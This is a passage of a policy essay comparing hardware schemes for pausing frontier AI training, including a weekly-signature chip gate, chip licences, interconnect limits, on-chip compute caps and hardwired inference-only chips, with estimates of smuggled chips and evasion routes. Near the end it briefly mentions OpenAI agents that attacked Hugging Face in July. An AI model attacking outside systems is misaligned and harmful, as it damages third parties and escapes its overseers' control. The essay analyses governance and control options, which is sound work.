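Current export policy also works against coverage. In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Eastland reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling it there. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the stronger Blackwell chips for at least 18 months. Each chip that China cannot buy gives its companies more reason to make their own, and foreign signers could not stop those chips from running. Selling gated chips to China would make more of its compute depend on the signatures, but it would also strengthen a rival in the years before any pause.

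### Smuggled chips and stockpiles

Smuggling is less of a threat to this scheme than to export controls, because a gated chip needs the weekly signature wherever it is. But smuggled chips aren't inspected, which gives smugglers more time to break the gate. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and installed 2,400 chips in a local data centre to fool inspectors before sending them on to China.

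The chips already smuggled have no gate. If the estimated 450,000 were 4.5% of the world's compute when the rule started, growth in the total would reduce their share to about 0.4% after two years, but they could still do as much work as before. Tavenner compares them to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026, so if the world's compute were cut by 99%, they could be a large part of what remained.

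Buyers could also stock up on ungated chips between the law's passage and its start date, though memory and packaging capacity would limit how many extra chips the industry could make. Suppose it made 20% more than planned in the year before the start date, and later purchases fell to match. At 3.3-fold annual growth, a year's output is about 70% of everything installed, so the ungated stock would be 14% larger. This would delay the 90% mark by only about six weeks.

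The larger danger is that a government expecting a pause could outbid others for the last ungated chips and store them. To limit this, the law could apply by date of manufacture rather than date of sale, so that a factory could not stockpile ungated chips and sell them for years afterwards. The November export rule gave qualifying shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive, and a gate rule could allow an equally short grace period.

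Governments could also require owners to register every ungated data-centre chip by the start date and make it illegal to run an unregistered one. Owners could keep using the registered chips until a pause, when inspectors would know from the register which buildings to visit.

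## A global on-off switch compared with finer limits

Inspectors with a complete register of AI chips would know where the world's chips are, but not whether they are being used for training or inference. Training produces a new model, and inference runs a finished one, for example when a hospital's software transcribes a consultation. The weekly signature Buterin proposes would apply to both. Most alternatives aim to stop training and let inference continue.

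### A pause that hospitals and banks have to live through

Suppose governments want to stop the training of new frontier models for a year, but hospitals use AI to read scans and banks use it to screen payments. Suppose also that the world has ten million equally powerful chips, and hospitals and banks need 300,000 of them. *AI inference needs new hardware*, a blog post by the chip company Normal Computing, cites a Deloitte projection that inference would take two-thirds of AI compute in 2026, up from a third in 2023. On that split, about 6.7 million chips would do inference and 3.3 million would do training and research.

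Suppose 90% of ten million chips need the weekly signature. If the signers withhold it, nine million chips stop and one million keep running. One million is more than hospitals and banks need, but those chips belong to whoever happened to own hardware that doesn't require the signature. Most hospitals rent computing from cloud companies, so the chips they rely on may be among those that stop.

The million chips left after a 90% cut could also train new models. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra in four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If somebody could bring the remaining chips together, a million would be enough for about ten such runs at once, and a 99% cut would leave enough for one. In this scenario the signature requirement would disrupt hospitals without fully stopping the training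 it was meant to prevent. Governments would still need a law against large training runs on ungated chips.

Hospitals could prepare for a cut by keeping their own workstations, because Buterin would exempt consumer hardware. According to *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a single device can run models of up to about 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, if they are compressed. Suppose 100,000 hospitals and banks each kept five workstations with a tenth of a data-centre chip's power. Together, the workstations would match the power of 50,000 chips, or 0.5% of the world's compute, which is within the 1% that a 99% cut would leave. The models would be weaker than the ones hospitals and banks normally use, and someone would have to test them in advance.

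### Licences issued chip by chip

With offline licensing, a regulator could renew the licences of chips that serve hospitals and let a frontier developer's licences lapse. The developer's chips would stop working as their existing licences ran out. This would require the regulator to know which chips each owner has, and would let it single out any owner.

It would be harder to know what a licensed chip is doing, because the same machines often do both training and inference. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an Amazon cluster of roughly 500,000 chips that both trains and serves Anthropic's Claude models. If the regulator renewed licences for all 6.7 million inference chips, an owner could gather 100,000 for training by diverting only 1.5% of them. The number needed for training would fall as training methods improve.

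AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a stopgap, that the United States could pause development by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. This rule needs no new hardware and would leave hospitals' services running, but somebody would have to check the companies' records.

### Limits on how many chips can work together

Training a large model usually requires many chips to exchange data constantly, so a limit on connections would affect training before it affected most inference. Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed both offline licensing and a "fixed set", in which chips in the same small group could exchange data at full speed but would have slow connections to chips outside it.

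When a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on many groups of chips, every group has to share a correction for each parameter after each step. At two bytes per correction, that is 140 gigabytes. If a step takes two seconds of computing and the connection carries a terabyte a second, sharing adds 0.14 seconds. With a limit on the connection of a gigabyte a second, sharing takes 140 seconds and the whole run takes about 66 times as long, so a four-month run would take 22 years.

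This limit would barely affect a hospital. A 1,000-word answer takes about six kilobytes, so the same slow connection could carry more than 150,000 answers a second. But the groups would have to be large enough to run the biggest models. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs the memory of at least 25 H100s.

Developers can reduce the effect of a connection limit by changing how they train. Researchers have published methods in which groups of chips train separately and merge their results only occasionally. If the groups in the example shared corrections every 500 steps, the limit would make the run only 14% slower, though the model might be somewhat worse. In another kind of training, a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. Much of that work is inference, which needs little traffic between groups.

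One way to enforce the limit, which O'Gara and colleagues describe, is to encrypt the links between chips, as in the flexHEG designs. They warn that any such mechanism has to work with many different chips and network layouts. Google, for example, links its TPUs directly in groups of thousands. A limit fixed at the factory would restrict training all the time, whereas a switch restricts it only when the signers use it. But a fixed limit would apply equally to every owner and require no reports on what the chips compute, though inspectors might want to check which chips are connected.

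### Rules about training runs

A chip with a programmable guarantee processor, as in the flexHEG designs, could count the computing that goes into each model. Suppose no model may use more than 10^26 operations. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models above that figure. Each chip would add its operations to a signed total that travels with the model, and would stop when the total reached the cap. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach the cap in 29 days. Inference changes no parameters, so it would not count toward the total, and hospitals and banks could keep using their models.

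The cap would have to fall as training methods improved. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match this year's capped model with 3.3 × 10^25 operations next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. The bodies that control the rules could lower the cap in an update if they agreed on how fast methods were improving. A bigger problem is that a developer could train a new model on the answers of a banned one. The new model's count of operations would start at zero, so the chip would allow the run.

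Chips cannot check compliance with some useful rules. On 30 November Dario Amodei suggested a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A chip can count operations, but it cannot detect which model wrote the training code.

Ansari calls on-chip metering the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals. It also needs the most information about what owners are doing. O'Gara and colleagues discuss ways to report only selected facts about a training run, but they also warn about surveillance and leaks of trade secrets. A chip that reported only "below the cap" would reveal little, but whoever writes the rules could ask for more later or write a rule that applies to a single company.

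*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies to such fears by separating a rule's direct effect from the powers a government takes to enforce it. Its guess is that the direct effect of chip rules would be to raise chip prices by a few percent. The enforcement powers are the better reason for concern here, because counting operations requires far more access than checking a weekly signature.

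### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, 26 researchers proposed a ten-year hardwired pause that would separate training from inference in the chips themselves, with factories making only "inference-only" chips. Krueger, one of the researchers, argues that such chips could not be used to advance the AI frontier even if somebody stole or smuggled them.

Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and another member of the group, told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations that training requires. It could also block any model that had not passed safety standards. Some chips would go further, with one approved model built into their wiring. Training requires repeatedly changing a model's parameters, which is impossible if they are part of the metal.

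Chips with an AI model built into the hardware already exist. The Next Platform (2026) reported in February that Taalas, a company of 25 people, had spent only $30 million on research and development to launch one. Changing the model means altering two of about 100 metal layers, which takes about two months, according to the newsletter article *AI baked into silicon*. Researchers in China, including some at the chipmaker Cambricon, proposed a similar design in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025).

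Few customers want a chip tied to one model while better models keep appearing. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue in Mint that a pause on new frontier models would remove this drawback.

#### Chips that can already train

The factories would need time to switch to inference-only chips, and all existing chips can be used for training. The plan is to register the existing chips, check that their owners are not training frontier models on them, and phase them out as inference-only chips replace them. Fithian expects owners to be easy to find because the chips are expensive and their purchases leave sales and tax records. A company that buys $10 million of computers will normally report them to the tax authorities, since hiding them would forfeit a large deduction. Krueger says the group's analysis suggests that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of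 existing chips.

If governments missed 0.1% of ten million chips, 10,000 would remain, a tenth of the number used for Astra. At today's efficiency, those chips would need 40 to 60 months to repeat that run. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after a little over two years they could repeat it in four to six months, and after about four years they could do a run effectively ten times larger in the same time. This assumes that one group held all the missing chips. But the 99.9% figure is also hard to reconcile with the estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China, unless governments could find nearly all of those too.

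The three professors accept that cheating may become easier to hide as training becomes more efficient. They say the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training efficiency improves.

#### Whether inference-only chips can really not train

The main technical doubt is whether a general inference chip would be bad enough at training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible and one to four years away. It notes that some chips now sold for inference could probably train models without much extra work, as a 2023 blog post showed for Amazon's Inferentia. Designers would have to make future chips deliberately inefficient at training, and owners would work hard to get around the inefficiency. Some existing chips may be unsuitable for training because they perform operations in a rigid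 order.

Chips with the model in the wiring avoid most of this doubt, but nobody can retrain the model on them. If doctors at a hospital in the scenario found that it misread a certain kind of scan, the hospital could add a check in other software or wait for replacement chips with a corrected model, which somebody would need permission to train.

Approving models also favours some developers over others. Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that existing frontier developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevent it. The professors would allow internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. Governments would presumably argue over who gets access.

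A hardwired pause would also be slow to end. Buterin's signers could restart every gated chip with one signature, whereas factories would have to start producing training-capable chips again, which might take years. The delay would make a hardwired pause harder to abandon on a whim, but it would be a serious drawback if the pause turned out to be a mistake.

### The schemes side by side

The table describes how each scheme would perform if it worked as designed. It treats the necessary hardware as already in place, except for the hardwired pause, because installing that hardware imposes the pause.

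| Test | Weekly signature | Chip-by-chip licences | Limits on links | Rules on training runs | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be singled out | Nobody, if all chips run the same firmware | Any owner | Nobody, if all groups have the same limit | Anyone the rules name | Developers without an approved model |
| Information needed | Proof that the gate is present | Each chip's identity and owner | Which chips are connected | Facts about each training run | A register of older chips and checks on their use |
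| Hospitals and banks | Lose most AI services | Keep them if the regulator chooses the right chips | Keep them | Keep them | Keep them, with few new models |
| Time to take effect | Up to a week, without a grace period | One licence period | At once, and permanently | One rule update | Years for the new chips, with checks on old ones meanwhile |
| Likely duration | One to two years | As long as the regulator refuses | Until training needs fewer links | As long as the cap keeps falling | About ten years |
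| Added hardware | A small gate and a clock | A gate and a counter | Controls on fast links | A separate processor | New chip designs |
| Effect of better algorithms | Remaining chips achieve more | Licensed chips are more useful for secret training | Separate groups can train together | The cap becomes too high | Hidden chips achieve more |

### How long rivals would keep to a pause

Any of these schemes would last only while the main governments preferred it to racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower has less and less to learn as it catches up, so the leader stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. In the model, the countries can sustain an agreement as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs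 no more than either country gains from cooperating.

Growth in compute gradually undermines the agreement. If a cheater's compute doubled in the first year of a pause, a secret project that would have taken 12 months at the start would take six, leaving the other country half as long to notice and respond. In one of Gan's examples, the countries can sustain cooperation through month 18.9, which is within Buterin's one to two years, but the figure depends on the example's assumptions. A hardwired pause would slow the growth in compute by ending production of chips capable of training, but better algorithms would still shorten secret projects.

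Opponents and supporters of a pause both appeal to the history of nuclear weapons. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion article, points out that five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force and four more countries have acquired them since. It credits American protection of allies more than the treaty for keeping the number low. Eichengreen and his co-authors think the same history shows that an agreement is worth trying. Four new nuclear states in half a century would be a good result, but a single secret frontier project could defeat a pause on AI training.

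China's participation is the usual sticking point. Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, said in October that a global pause would be hard to enforce and that China would not stop, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. The hardwired-pause research assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify the other's compliance. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

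Governments might be able to verify an agreement without waiting for new chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier companies and could read their internal messages and work logs. This could start much sooner than any hardware scheme and would detect new algorithms as well as large training runs. But it would expose far more trade secrets than a licence check or a cap on training.

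### Whether anyone would use so blunt a switch

If withholding a signature would disrupt hospitals and banks as well as AI developers, the signers may never dare to do it. Developers who expected this would have little reason to slow down, so the scheme would be expensive to build and have no effect.

A cheaper pause is easier to begin. Suppose that stopping all gated chips would cost the world $5 trillion, that stopping only training would cost $500 billion, and that either would prevent a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. On these invented figures, signers who weighed costs against benefits would stop training once they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%, but would stop everything only at 5%. Early warnings tend to be weak, so signers who could only stop everything might wait too long.

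Some evidence suggests that a training pause would do much less economic harm than Buterin's switch. When AI companies' shares fell in September after the calls for a slowdown, analysts pointed out that existing models could keep serving customers during a training pause, and one of them, Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis, expected no "material slowdown" in growth (Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026)). That expectation would not hold for Buterin's switch, which would also stop the chips that serve customers.

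The scheme would also fail several tests that Fist, Khan and colleagues set for government action in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want measures to target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. They are not certain that slowing AI is worthwhile at all. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers' proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would turn off and when. Under Buterin's scheme, every chip that needs the signatures would stop, but the decision about when to stop them is left almost entirely to the signers.

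However, which danger the limits are meant to prevent matters more than their cost. A ban on training would not stop a dangerous model that already exists, because running it requires only inference. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did not need a new training run. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on inference separately from restrictions on training, and gives uncontrolled automated AI research as one reason to restrict inference. A hardwired pause would leave approved models running on a growing number of chips. If one of them turned out to be dangerous, a switch that also stops inference would be more useful.

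This is closer to the emergency Buterin has in mind, in which near-superintelligent AI shows signs of doing things that risk catastrophe. His switch might then be worth the harm to hospitals, but it is a poor way to delay the next generation of models.

#### Buterin's reply about exemptions

Buterin's case for bluntness, in *d/acc*, is that finer control would invite exemptions, especially for militaries, and would let one side limit its rivals.

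Both concerns apply strongly to chip-by-chip licences, since a government that issued them could supply its own army and refuse a rival country's companies. They also apply to programmable rules if the signers can approve a rule that names particular users. The hardwired pause would spread its restrictions more evenly, but someone would still approve the models and run the scientific preserves. A uniform limit on links leaves no obvious room for favouritism and could still leave inference alone, which weakens Buterin's argument that a gate must be all-or-nothing to be fair.

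His reply also does not fully deal with the problem of use. If hospitals could not get an exemption during a pause, they would demand one beforehand, probably as permission to buy ungated chips. Cloud companies that served hospitals would ask for the same. A rigid gate might therefore move the argument about exemptions from the pause to the purchase of hardware, where fewer people would notice it.

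### Switches with more than two settings

A universal signature requirement could slow chips that lack a signature without stopping them, as an expired licence does in the RAND scheme. If 95% of compute were gated and chips without a signature ran at 10% speed, total compute would fall by 85.5%. For a 90% cut, those chips could run at no more than about 5% speed.

At 5% speed, the ten million chips in the scenario would do the work of about 975,000, including the ungated ones. Hospitals and banks need 300,000, so cloud companies could serve them by turning away most other customers, and the signers would not have to choose who gets access. But an answer that normally takes three seconds could take a minute, which is tolerable for consultation notes but too slow for approving a card payment. Large developers would also keep 5% of their computing power. One with a million chips would have the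 equivalent of 50,000 and could repeat the Astra run in eight to twelve months.

A better hybrid would combine the weekly signature with a limit on fast links between chips. Each week the signers would publish two licences, both valid on every chip. Chips without the "link licence" could exchange data quickly only within small groups, say of 72, and chips without the "run licence" would stop. The signers could withhold the link licence to slow the training of new models, and withhold both in an emergency involving a model already running.

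The two licences could also require different numbers of signatures. If the link licence needed all three and the run licence any two, one signer could block large training runs, but it would take two to shut the chips down completely. The 14% yearly chance of an accidental lapse, calculated earlier for a 3-of-3 rule, would then apply only to the link licence, and such a lapse would interrupt large training runs but not hospitals' services.

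This design keeps the equal treatment in Buterin's proposal and answers much of the objection that an on-off switch is too blunt. Nobody has built it, and it would need protected controls on the links as well as on the chip's ability to run. As with any limit on links, developers could get around it by training in separate groups of chips and merging the results. The signers could make the groups smaller, but eventually the largest existing models would no longer fit in them.

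The AI Kill Switch Act would also allow either a slowdown or a full stop, but only of individual models. The Department of Homeland Security would give the orders, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to James (2026), *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train, the same kind of threshold that Buterin criticised in California's SB-1047. A universal signature with two settings would not need such a threshold, because it would depend only on how many chips were working together.

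The signature requirement could also be combined with the hardwired pause. Training-capable chips would need the weekly signature while factories switched to inference-only designs, so governments could stop the old chips if registration or inspections failed. Hospitals could move to the new chips first, so they could keep working if the old ones were stopped. If the inference-only chips also needed a signature, the signers could stop an approved model that proved dangerous. Without that requirement, a ten-year programme to prevent new models would steadily increase the number of chips that no signer could switch off.
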